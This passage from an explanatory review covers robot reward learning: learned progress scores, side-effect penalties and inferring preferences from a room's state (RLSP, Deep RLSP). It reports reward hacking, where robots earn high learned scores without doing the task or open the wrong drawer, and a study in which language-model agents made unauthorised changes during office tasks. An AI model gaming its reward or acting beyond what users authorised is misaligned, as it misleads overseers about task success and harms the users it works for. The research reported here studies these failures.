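Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of these models with human judgments of real robot attempts. The models were ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained on progress labels. They agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, GVL and ReWiND keep raising their scores as a robot pours nuts, even though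 some miss the plate.

Other methods rely less on the score. *RARM* (2026) turns a single successful demonstration into a progress reward that depends on the model's confidence. *ProgAgent* adds an adversarial step during the robot's training to correct high scores given to states that merely look familiar.

The most direct repair is to record failures and mark what went wrong. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, do this without asking anyone how much progress a dropped cup represents. They keep time labels for clean successes. For flawed attempts, annotators mark where progress stalled, went backwards or recovered, and the network learns only that some moments should score lower than others. For a drop followed by a recovery, the penalty is

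max(0, p(down) − min(p(before), p(after)) + m)²

Here p(down) is the score while the cup is on the table, p(before) and p(after) are the scores before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a safety margin. If p(before) is 0.60, p(after) is 0.65, and m is 0.2, there is no penalty only if p(down) is 0.40 or less.

Nie and colleagues used about 100,000 recordings of real robots. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the events independently, and other people reviewed the disagreements. The resulting model, Event2Reward, added potential-based shaping to a reward for success in 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO collection. With the same amount of practice, robots averaged 62.5% success with Event2Reward, 44.4% with the success reward alone, and about 48% with either Robometer or Robo-Dopamine. On one group of ten tasks, adding Robometer's progress score lowered success by ten percentage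 points compared with using no progress reward, so a bad shaping reward can hurt performance when training is limited.

The results on real robots were similar. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, such as pushing in an Ethernet plug, average success was 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% without a progress reward. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%.

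### What robots do with a learned score

A model that estimates progress well in recorded videos may still make errors when a robot searches for ways to raise its estimates. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks, mostly simulated. The robots began with random actions, and their only reward was a model's estimate of progress. When GPT-5 provided the estimates, robots reached 50% success on only seven tasks, and on only five when Gemini did. Most failures were cases of *reward hacking*, in which the robot earned high progress estimates without doing the task.

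Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 to reason about each video step before scoring it. The model reached 50% on 24 tasks, and its failures came more often from scores that were too flat or noisy to guide learning. The reward in this experiment was the progress estimate itself, not the increase in it, so a robot could keep collecting reward by staying in a position where the task looked almost finished.

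Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a type of exploitation that is harder to notice, because the robot also gets better at its task. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before the extra training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They then continued its training with different rewards and measured the change in percentage points:

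| Reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score, with its recommended settings | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of the correct drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With the learned rewards, the robot learned to open drawers but not to reliably choose the correct one. The same problem appeared on a physical robot, where training with Robometer in simulation raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

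Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because in most failures the robot achieved very little, which is easy to recognise. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as high as a success and far above the 0.32 average for all attempts, so training moved the robot towards both. In a set of smaller drawer experiments, the gap between the scores for wrong drawers and for the average attempt predicted the damage well (a correlation of 0.80), while Robometer's ability to tell wrong drawers from successes hardly predicted it (0.10).

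Robometer's developers included failed and flawed attempts in its training data, but this was not enough to prevent errors. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which object the instruction named. Luo and colleagues suggest training on examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

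### How much comes from extra supervision

Someone who marks a dropped cup as a setback is deliberately showing the network what counts as progress, so the annotation isn't a weak signal. Nie and colleagues tested how much these annotations matter by comparing versions of the reward model on four LIBERO tasks, using the robot's average success rate over the course of its training. The rate was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% with the marked events. It fell back to 19.1% when they kept the extra recordings in the training mixture but switched off the penalty for misordered events, so the gain came from the judgments about the recordings.

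The kind of label also mattered. Labels for only which of two whole attempts was better gave 19.4%, no better than using time alone. A failed attempt can include good work and a successful one can include a drop, so a label for the whole attempt doesn't identify when things went wrong.

Time labels were still useful. A model further trained on marked events alone ordered those moments correctly more often than the combined model (59% against 54%), but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a video. Differences that small give a robot almost no reward signal, and the robot learned less than it did with the combined model.

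The amount of annotation can be small. For each real-robot task, Nie and colleagues adapted the model with five successful and five flawed attempts, and marking the flawed ones took about a minute. In one group of simulated tasks, leaving out the large annotated collection lowered the final success rate only from 72.2% to 70.1%, though both versions still learned from annotated attempts at those tasks.

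Other repairs also depend on added information. Much of SOLE-R1's training used simulated mistakes, with progress calculated from the true positions of the gripper and the objects. When Schroeder and colleagues removed these mistakes and kept only expert videos and reversed clips, reward hacking increased substantially. Tian and colleagues found that written descriptions of failures hardly helped GVL. Videos of real failures raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. It improved by about 10% on pouring and tool use, but only after the researchers added step-by-step scores that agreed with human preferences.

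Luo and colleagues fixed the drawer problem without labelling any attempts. After each attempt, they used the simulator to return every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, then gave Robometer the altered pictures. On attempts from before the extra training, opening the wrong drawer now scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. Training with these scores raised correct openings by 14.1 points and wrong ones by only 1.9, about the same as training with the simulator's own record of success. But the method requires a simulator that can move objects back and a designer who specifies which objects the task concerns.

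TimeRewarder's results also depend on extra information, because the robot received a large bonus whenever the simulator confirmed success. When Liu and colleagues ran the experiment without that bonus, they reported no successes within the 200,000 steps, although their wording leaves it unclear whether this covers every method or only a baseline they had added. By the end, the robot had learned to complete part of the task.

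## What does the present state of a room reveal about what people want?

A video of someone putting a cup on a shelf shows a robot what to do, but rarely what to leave alone. People giving instructions likewise mention what they want changed and forget the many things they want to stay the same, because those things are already as they like them. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns a point for each dish it serves. While rushing, it might track dirt onto clean furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, since it loses no points for either.

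Recent language models have this problem too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made a change the user hadn't authorised. For example, a model might reply to a customer as requested and then comment on a linked internal ticket. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

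Shah and colleagues argue that a robot can get some of the missing information from the room itself. By the time the robot arrives in a home, the people there have already brought the room closer to what they want. This explains why doing nothing is usually a safe default. If Alice has arranged a room to suit herself, most changes will make it worse for her.

The argument depends on which features of the room took effort. Alice had to take care to keep her vase intact, but dust settles on it whatever she does, so the robot has no reason to conclude that she likes dust. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a spotless carpet on one of two routes to the same place. People must have chosen the other route on purpose, so the robot should probably keep off the carpet too. The present state can also reveal what tasks people want done. If there is a basket of apples beside an apple tree, someone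 must have picked them, and the robot can infer that this person wants apples.

### How strongly an intact vase suggests care

Suppose Alice is either careful or indifferent. On each step near the vase, a careful Alice breaks it with probability 0.01 and an indifferent one with probability 0.1. After n such steps, the vase survives with probability 0.99ⁿ if she is careful and 0.9ⁿ if she is indifferent. An intact vase therefore favours care by a factor of

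(0.99 / 0.9)ⁿ = 1.1ⁿ

| Steps near the vase | Survives if she is careful | Survives if she is indifferent | Odds in favour of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 40 | 67% | 1.5% | 45 to 1 |

If the robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice is careful, 20 steps raise it to 87%, while a single step raises it only to 52%. The increase depends on the number of steps on which she could have hit the vase, not on how long she has lived in the house.

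The robot may not know how often she passed the vase. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to have passed it for 20 steps or never gone near it. The vase then survives with probability 0.91 if she is careful and 0.56 if she is indifferent, so the odds that she is careful are only 1.6 to 1.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), extends this calculation from two types of Alice to every possible set of reward weights θ. It replaces the fixed chances of breakage with a simulation of how Alice would behave. The robot needs a list of features, a model of how the world responds to each action, and the number of steps, T, that Alice has been acting. She began in state s₋T, and the robot finds the room in state s₀.

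For any θ, the Boltzmann model gives Alice's chance of taking each action. The probability of a complete history is then

p(history | θ) = p(s₋T) · Π P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The product runs over all T steps. At each step it multiplies the chance that Alice chooses an action by the chance that the world responds as it did. The robot sees only the final state, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end there:

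p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

RLSP looks for the weights that maximise this total, using a *prior* (an assumption about the weights made before the robot sees the room) that favours weights near zero.

People seem to interpret rooms in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people drawings of 23 small rooms. Each had up to three doors, three possible destinations and a pile of cookie crumbs. The participants judged where the person who dropped the crumbs was going and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used. The researchers' model estimated the total probability of the paths that could have left crumbs in that spot, much as RLSP adds up histories. Its answers correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgments and tended to be uncertain for the same rooms. The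 participants' task was easier than the robot's, though, because the instructions told them that the person had walked directly to one of the three destinations.

RLSP finds the weights by *gradient ascent*. It starts with a guess and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that makes the observed room more likely. That direction, the gradient, is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(history | θ)

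In words, the algorithm works out how to change the weights to make each possible history more likely, then averages these changes. A history counts for more if it is a more probable explanation of the room under the current guess. When every action has a predictable result, the change for one history is simply

∇ ln p(history | θ) = F(history) − E[F | s₋T, θ]

F(history) is the total of each feature over the history. The other term is the total the robot would expect if Alice started from the same place and had weights θ. If an action's result depends partly on chance, a further term corrects for this, so that the algorithm doesn't treat a lucky outcome as something Alice chose.

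Suppose the robot starts with every weight at zero. The simulated Alice then has no preferences, so she wanders at random and spends, say, an average of three steps in a room with a broken vase. Nobody can mend the vase, so every history that ends with it intact contains zero steps with a broken vase. The gradient for the weight on broken vases is 0 − 3 = −3, and the robot lowers that weight. The simulated Alice then avoids the vase more often, so the next gradient is smaller. Without the prior, the weight would keep falling, because a stronger dislike of broken vases would always make the intact one slightly more likely.

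With five possible actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible histories, far too many to simulate one at a time. RLSP avoids listing them by working forwards one step at a time and storing combined totals for all the histories that reach each state. This is exact, but it requires a list of every state, which is feasible only in a small gridworld. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the exact calculation with learned models so that the method could work in larger environments.

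The choice of features also matters. If the reward could be any function of the state, a reward of 1 for this exact room and 0 for everything else would explain the room very well, but the robot would learn from it only to leave everything alone. Limiting the reward to hand-picked features, such as the number of broken vases, rules out rewards like this.

### Combining the room with the instruction

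The inferred reward usually gives a robot little to do by itself. RLSP assumes that Alice's efforts led to the present state, so that state is likely to score as high as any other, and the robot can simply stay still. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred weights to the weights in Alice's instruction:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ·θ_spec

Here θ_Alice comes from the room, θ_spec comes from the instruction, and λ sets how much weight the instruction gets. Suppose the robot receives a reward of λ for each step it spends at the purple door, and going around the vase delays it by two steps. The detour then reduces its total reward by 2λ. If a broken vase reduces the reward by 2 on each of the ten remaining steps, breaking it reduces the total by 20. The robot will go around the vase if λ is below 10 and break it if λ is above 10, even though it has inferred the same thing about Alice in both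 cases.

Shah and colleagues tuned this trade-off for both RLSP and the methods they compared it with, so the comparison is fair. But designers can tune λ to get the right behaviour only where they already know what that behaviour is, and in a real home they would have to guess.

They also tried using the instruction as the prior, so that the robot starts by assuming Alice's preferences are probably close to what she asked for. But Alice probably gave the instruction because she wants something about the room to change, so it will differ in a predictable way from the preferences that produced the room. This is a problem for the method, even though it may look more principled than simple addition. In tests, the two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that simple addition was slightly more robust to the choice of trade-off.

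### Penalising change instead

A robot can also avoid side effects without inferring anything about Alice, if its designer penalises it for changing things. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties and with a robot that follows only its instruction.

The simpler penalty compares the features of the current state with those of the state the robot found:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖

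Under this rule, any departure from the original features costs something, whoever or whatever caused it.

The other penalty, *relative reachability*, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how many possible states the robot has made harder or impossible to reach, compared with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

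The sum runs over all N states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the version that Shah and colleagues used, the time needed doesn't matter, so if actions have predictable results, R is 1 when the robot can reach x and 0 when it can't.

A room with ten places to stand and three vases, each either intact or broken, has 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 states. If the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 40 states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can no longer reach 70 states, and the penalty is 0.875. A simpler rule based only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so the robot has no reason to spare the other two vases after breaking the first.

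The choice of baseline matters too. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer in a restaurant. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so when relative reachability used that state as its baseline, the robot took the sushi off the belt. Using the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but can lead the robot to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another gridworld, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so under some versions of the penalty the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

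Shah and colleagues compared the robot's world with one in which the robot does nothing, and ignored how long it takes to reach each state. This combination avoided both problems in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, so it was a reasonable method to compare with RLSP.

However, these penalties apply to harmful and welcome changes alike. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot sent to get coffee might buy it instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. Krakovna and colleagues address this by balancing the penalty against the reward for the task. A robot asked for an omelette should break eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty. This works only if the robot's instructions include a reward for the result that requires the change.

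### What happened in the gridworlds

Shah and colleagues designed small environments in which the instruction to the robot usually omits something Alice wants. For the main comparison, they told the robot where everything was when Alice began.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
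| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred a small positive weight on standing on carpet, because most routes to Alice's door crossed one, although Alice had no interest in carpets. The mistake did no harm in this room, but it shows how easily a feature that merely accompanies a goal can receive some weight.

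The toy train runs around a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. Its position keeps changing, so the robot with the simple penalty immediately broke the train to stop it moving. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since the train would have moved in the same way whatever Alice wanted. But it gave a negative weight to a broken train, because Alice had evidently avoided stepping on it.

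RLSP left the moving toy train alone, contrary to a prediction that Krakovna and colleagues make in a later version of their paper. They expect RLSP to interfere with changes it didn't cause, because it treats the starting state as a baseline. That criticism fits the simple penalty better, because the penalty compares each state directly with the first one. RLSP instead infers which features Alice's choices explain, and it can do so correctly if its model of the world is right. If the model were wrong, RLSP could still interfere. For example, a robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice had worked to make her vases dusty, and try to keep them that way.

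In the apple environment, the instruction gives no reward for anything. There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred that Alice wants apples in the basket. It also gave a negative weight to apples on trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple. The robot then began to pick apples, which the side-effect penalties couldn't have made it do because they only discourage actions.

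### The missing battery

The battery tests use a sturdier train, which stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two spare batteries when Alice began. When the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. Alice wants the robot to go to the purple door and the train to keep running. The instruction covers both goals in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

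Both penalties count using a battery as damage. In the easy version, the robot earns a reward when the train is running, so it still delivers the battery if the penalty is small enough. In the hard version, it has no such reward, so it lets the train stop. With RLSP, the robot picks up the battery, goes to the purple door, and leaves the door only to deliver the battery to the train.

RLSP inferred both that Alice wants a running train and that she dislikes batteries. When Alice puts a battery in the train, she keeps it running and also reduces the number of spare batteries. She would therefore act in much the same way, and leave almost the same room, whether she loved the train or wanted to get rid of batteries. RLSP divided the weight between these two explanations.

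In this gridworld, either explanation leads the robot to put the last battery in the train, so the test counts as a success. A room with a bin could distinguish the two explanations, because a robot whose objective penalized batteries might throw away spares that Alice was saving. Collecting more rooms would help only if some of them allowed Alice to run the train and get rid of batteries separately, and some differences between goals never affect behaviour.

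### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

In the only failure in the table, the robot broke the far-away vase because Alice's sensible routes never went near it. Shah and colleagues then repeated the tests without telling the robot the starting state, so it had to treat every possible starting state as equally likely.

Surprisingly, this fixed the failure. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to her destination would have gone through the vase. The robot now had to consider that possibility, and in those histories an intact vase was evidence that she cared about it. As a rough illustration using the earlier calculation, a robot that knows Alice never passed the vase keeps its odds at 1 to 1, while one that thinks there was an even chance she passed it for 20 steps raises them to 1.6 to 1.

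But the robot was right partly by luck. Alice never went near this vase, so if she had been indifferent to it, she would have left the room in the same state and the robot would have drawn the same conclusion. Its ignorance made it more cautious without giving it any information about her. This caution is often worthwhile, because an unnecessary detour usually does less harm than a broken vase.

In the room where Alice had to avoid the vase, not knowing the starting state weakened the evidence about her preferences. RLSP inferred a smaller negative weight on broken vases because it now considered histories in which she never had a chance to break one. The robot still avoided the vase. RLSP's mistaken inference that Alice liked carpets almost disappeared, because many of the additional histories didn't cross a carpet.

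The weight on apples in the basket also fell, because one or two might have been there before Alice arrived, but the robot still picked apples. In the battery environment, RLSP mistakenly put a very small positive weight on the train losing charge, but the robot still delivered the battery in both versions.

### When the robot is wrong about how long Alice was there

RLSP also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice has taken. Shah and colleagues varied this value but kept the room the same.

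If T is too short, the robot learns too little, because someone who has taken only one or two actions could be pursuing almost any goal. In the vase calculation, assuming one step instead of 20 reduces the odds from 6.7:1 to 1.1:1.

If the assumed time horizon T is too long, RLSP still tends to learn what the robot should avoid. A vase that seems to have survived longer looks like stronger evidence that Alice cares about it, so assuming she spent 40 steps near it instead of 20 raises the odds that she cares to 45 to 1. This did not change the test results, because Alice did care. If she had been indifferent and the vase had survived by luck, the same mistake would have made the robot far too confident that she cared.

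Inferences about tasks are more sensitive to an overestimate of how much time Alice had. Two apples look like a reasonable result for a short period of work, but if the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it infers that she can't want apples very much, because she could have picked many more.

Performance on the battery test drops for a similar reason. The train's state shows that it received its new battery two steps before the robot arrived. With T set to 100, Alice must have waited until the 98th step to deliver it. She would have acted much sooner if she had wanted either a running train or to get rid of batteries, so no reward function explains the delay well.

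In these tests, a robot with the wrong value of T generally did about as well as one that followed the instruction alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside gridworlds, because people make long plans and a robot that considers only part of a plan may infer the wrong goal. The algorithm also assumes that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. A robot that arrived the day before she moved house might therefore infer that she wants her belongings kept in boxes.

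### Rooms arranged by real people

Research on household robots offers some evidence about real arrangements, although most of these robots use patterns in where objects are and don't simulate the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements from 72 people, who placed household objects in pictures of fridges, pantries and other storage spaces. They tested how well different methods could predict where each person would put new objects. Methods that used both the objects already in place and the person's earlier arrangements did better than methods that used only one.

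A single state seems to contain useful information, but often not enough. Ramachandruni and Chernova note that methods based only on the current scene do poorly when few objects are in place, and *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) still lists this as a difficulty. People are also less consistent than the simulated users in some earlier datasets. In one example, a person preferred to keep the peanut butter beside the bread but put it on different shelves at different times. A robot that saw only one of those arrangements could easily mistake a convenient spot for a firm preference.

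Like the missing battery, an arrangement can have several explanations. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) models four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, it is easy to reach, it belongs with related objects, or people would expect to find it there. A mug beside the kettle is consistent with at least three of them. If the kettle moves to a high shelf, a robot needs to know whether Alice kept her mug there because it was near the kettle or because it was easy to reach.

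### A preference for things as they are

RLSP tends to favour the present state, while instructions usually ask for a change. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example of a messy room, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to clean, even if Alice has asked it to, because she evidently left the room messy. She may have had no time or energy to tidy up. RLSP can represent that tidying leaves less time for other goals, but its rewards depend only on states, so it can't represent tidying as tiring or unpleasant.

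Shah and colleagues suggest two ideas for future work, neither of which they tested. The first is to separate Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, from the conditions she wants to preserve while she does it, such as keeping the vase intact. The robot could then add only the conditions to its instruction. One room may not be enough to tell the two apart, but if several people with different tasks all leave the vases intact, the robot could reasonably treat what they have in common as a condition. The second idea is for the robot to use the inferred reward to notice a conflict and ask Alice what she wants.

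Nobody asked the robot to pick apples in the apple test, and Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that a robot should act on a task it has inferred. It might do that task instead of the one Alice gave it. She might also have enough apples already, or enjoy picking them herself. If the robot wrongly believes she cares about a vase, it usually just takes a short detour, but if it's wrong about a task, it can spend all its time on something she doesn't want.

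Finally, some of the things people value most are not the result of anything they did. People want breathable air, for example, but they did not arrange for the atmosphere to contain enough oxygen. Shah and colleagues point out that the atmosphere meets this preference in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer it. The algorithm could even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since human activity has steadily added it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems, which could affect conditions that people have never had to protect.

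## Does inference from a few observed states work outside gridworlds?

RLSP needs a list of every possible state, but a robot's joints can take infinitely many positions. Lindner and colleagues therefore developed Deep RLSP, which estimates the same gradient from a sample of possible pasts, and tested it on simulated robots.

### Simulating backwards, then forwards

A simulator normally takes a state and an action and returns the next state. To sample pasts, Deep RLSP has to run in the other direction, so it trains two neural networks. The *inverse policy* takes a state and guesses which action led to it. The *inverse dynamics model* takes that state and action and estimates the state before. Alternating between them builds a possible past one step at a time, with probability

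P(past | s₀) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ₊₁) · P(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The product runs over the T steps before the observed state s₀. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy that does well under the current reward weights, and train the inverse policy on its behaviour.
2. Simulate many pasts backwards from s₀ and total each feature along the way.
3. Go to the state where each past begins, simulate forwards from there with the policy from step 1, and total the features again.
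4. Change the weights in proportion to the backward totals minus the forward totals.

For example, if the current weights wrongly favour broken vases, the policy breaks the vase in the forward runs. The vase stays intact in every backward run, so step 4 lowers the weight on broken vases. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs contain the same features on average.

Lindner and colleagues made training easier by ignoring information about where the person started. If Alice walks out of San Francisco airport, her most likely flight depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo, but Deep RLSP doesn't use her starting point. This means T doesn't have to match the real length of the past, so the algorithm can begin with one step and gradually increase to ten. It could in principle infer that the person began in s₀ and did nothing, but this didn't happen in the experiments.

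### Learning the features

Shah and colleagues chose their features by hand, so raising the reward of s₀ also raises the reward of other states that share those features, and the agent learns something it can use elsewhere. A neural network that computed the reward directly from a robot's raw state could instead learn to reward only the exact state observed, which would be useless, because a single state isn't enough to determine which of its many properties matter.

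Deep RLSP avoids this by first learning its features from other data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that turns each state into a list of numbers (here 30) and learns to reconstruct the state from them. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the algorithm has to infer only 30 weights from the observed state.

The autoencoder and the inverse dynamics model learn mainly from robots moving at random, which limits what they can represent. For example, a pole balanced on a cart falls quickly if the cart moves at random, so the inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced pole looks like. Lindner and colleagues had to add recordings of an expert policy balancing the pole, so the method used more information than the observed states.

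Features that describe a scene accurately may also leave out what matters to a person. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this in a gridworld where an agent earns reward by collecting apples. If the agent takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking apples away. The agent can scare the human off with an electric fence, but running the fence reduces its reward, so the best strategy is to switch it on just before the human starts taking apples.

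Wichers trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to recognise when the human was content, meaning neither angry nor scared off by the fence. Wichers measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random content moment higher than a random discontented one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| The trained agent's internal activations | 0.93 |
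| The picture of the gridworld | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| An autoencoder's compressed picture | 0.60 |

The autoencoder did worst, although its reconstructions were accurate enough to count the apples. The agent's activations helped only when the human's anger affected its reward. This result comes from one small gridworld, but it suggests that Deep RLSP's features could easily miss what a person cares about. The agent's own features have a different limitation, because an agent that needs to predict retaliation has no reason to track wishes the human can't enforce. Wichers proposed using the classifier as a new reward for the agent but did not test this.

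### Results from 1, 10 and 50 states

Lindner and colleagues used three simulated machines: a pole on a cart, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained a reference agent on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its attempts. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from these states. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward and scored it with the true reward.

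One baseline for Deep RLSP is GAIL, an imitation method that rewards an agent when a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. For every state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL also received the action that followed and the next state. The "resemblance only" column shows a simplified version of Deep RLSP that ignores the past. All scores except the reference are averages of three runs.

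| Task (reference score) | States | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole (1,000) | 1 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| | 10 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| | 50 | 339 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| | 10 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| | 50 | 6,078 | 4,504 | −54 |
| Run backwards (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| | 10 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
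| | 50 | 7,588 | 11,616 | 2,113 |
| Hop forwards (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |
| | 10 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |
| | 50 | 1,667 | 2,078 | 508 |

Deep RLSP achieved between a third and three-fifths of the reference score on the running tasks, where GAIL mostly failed. It did better with ten observed states than with one, but using 50 brought no clear further gain.

The pole scores vary widely between runs. With one observed state, the three runs average 303 with a standard error of 299, which is possible only if the agent balanced the pole for most of the attempt in one run and dropped it almost at once in the other two. The figures for 10 and 50 states imply the same pattern.

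The hopping scores depend on how the test treats falls. For the scores in the table, a fall lowers the score but the attempt continues. In the standard version, a fall ends the attempt. Deep RLSP averaged at most 72 there because its hopper jumped but often fell over, while GAIL scored up to 991 by standing still or falling slowly.

### When is it enough to resemble the observed state?

The simplified version is an *ablation*, a test that removes part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Lindner and colleagues call it AverageFeatures. It has no inverse policy, no inverse dynamics and no model of a person. It takes the features of the observed state, φ(s₀), scales them to a total length of 1, and uses them as the reward weights:

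θ = φ(s₀) / ‖φ(s₀)‖

r(s) = θ · φ(s)

With several observed states, the method first averages their features. The idea is that a skilled agent was in the observed states, so similar states are probably good.

From a single state, this method scored 12,443 on running backwards, or 93% of the reference, while Deep RLSP scored 5,730. It failed completely on the pole task, scoring 6 against 303. Lindner and colleagues were surprised by how well it did overall, and concluded that one state specifies running very well even without information about how the body moves.

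The formula may explain why the two tasks had such different results. It rewards a state for having more of the observed features, not for matching them exactly. For example, if a runner had only two features, backward speed and lean, an observed state with a speed of 5 and no lean would give weights of 1 and 0. Running at a speed of 10 would then earn twice as much reward as the observed state. The agent therefore learns to run backwards as fast as it can, which is the real goal.

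For example, a pole's state could have two features, its angle and how fast that angle is changing. When the pole is well balanced, both are close to zero, say 0.01 and −0.02. Scaling these up gives weights of 0.45 and −0.89. The reward for a perfectly still, upright pole is then 0, while the reward for an angle of 0.1 and a rate of −0.2 is ten times that of the observed state. The agent therefore gets more reward for exaggerating a tiny wobble. The autoencoder's real features are less tidy than this, but the example fits the scores.

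A single state also shows more about success at running than at balancing. The observed states include speeds as well as positions, so one state can show whether a runner is moving fast in the right direction, which is the goal at each moment. A pole that is upright now may be about to fall, so balancing depends on what the agent does next.

Deep RLSP probably does worse on backward running because of its extra networks. Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train good inverse models, and errors in the simulated pasts affect the reward. If the goal is already clear from a single state, reasoning about the past adds these errors without much benefit.

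Shah and colleagues' gridworlds show what resemblance leaves out. Lindner and colleagues used the original hand-picked features for these tests, and Deep RLSP behaved correctly wherever the exact algorithm had. AverageFeatures failed in several of them:

- **Vase:** The relevant feature is the number of broken vases, which is zero in the observed room. AverageFeatures therefore gave it no weight, and the robot broke the vase. Counting intact vases instead would probably have fixed this.
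- **Batteries:** One spare battery was left, so AverageFeatures inferred that spare batteries are good and should not be used up. It had no way to take into account that Alice had just used one to keep the train running.
- **Apples:** The robot did put apples in the basket. But the observed state also included the robot's location, so it earned reward for staying there and avoided the furthest tree.

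Deep RLSP handles the vase example correctly because it compares the intact vase with what would have happened if Alice had wanted something else. AverageFeatures uses only the current amount of each feature, so it misses anything Alice prevented or gave up.

Resemblance alone can therefore be enough when the goal is visible throughout good behaviour and more of it is always better. Speed meets both conditions, but many household goals don't, because people usually want a particular amount of something, such as a comfortable temperature. The MuJoCo test also favoured resemblance because its states came from an expert in the middle of the task, whereas a room that someone left an hour ago contains only the results of their actions.

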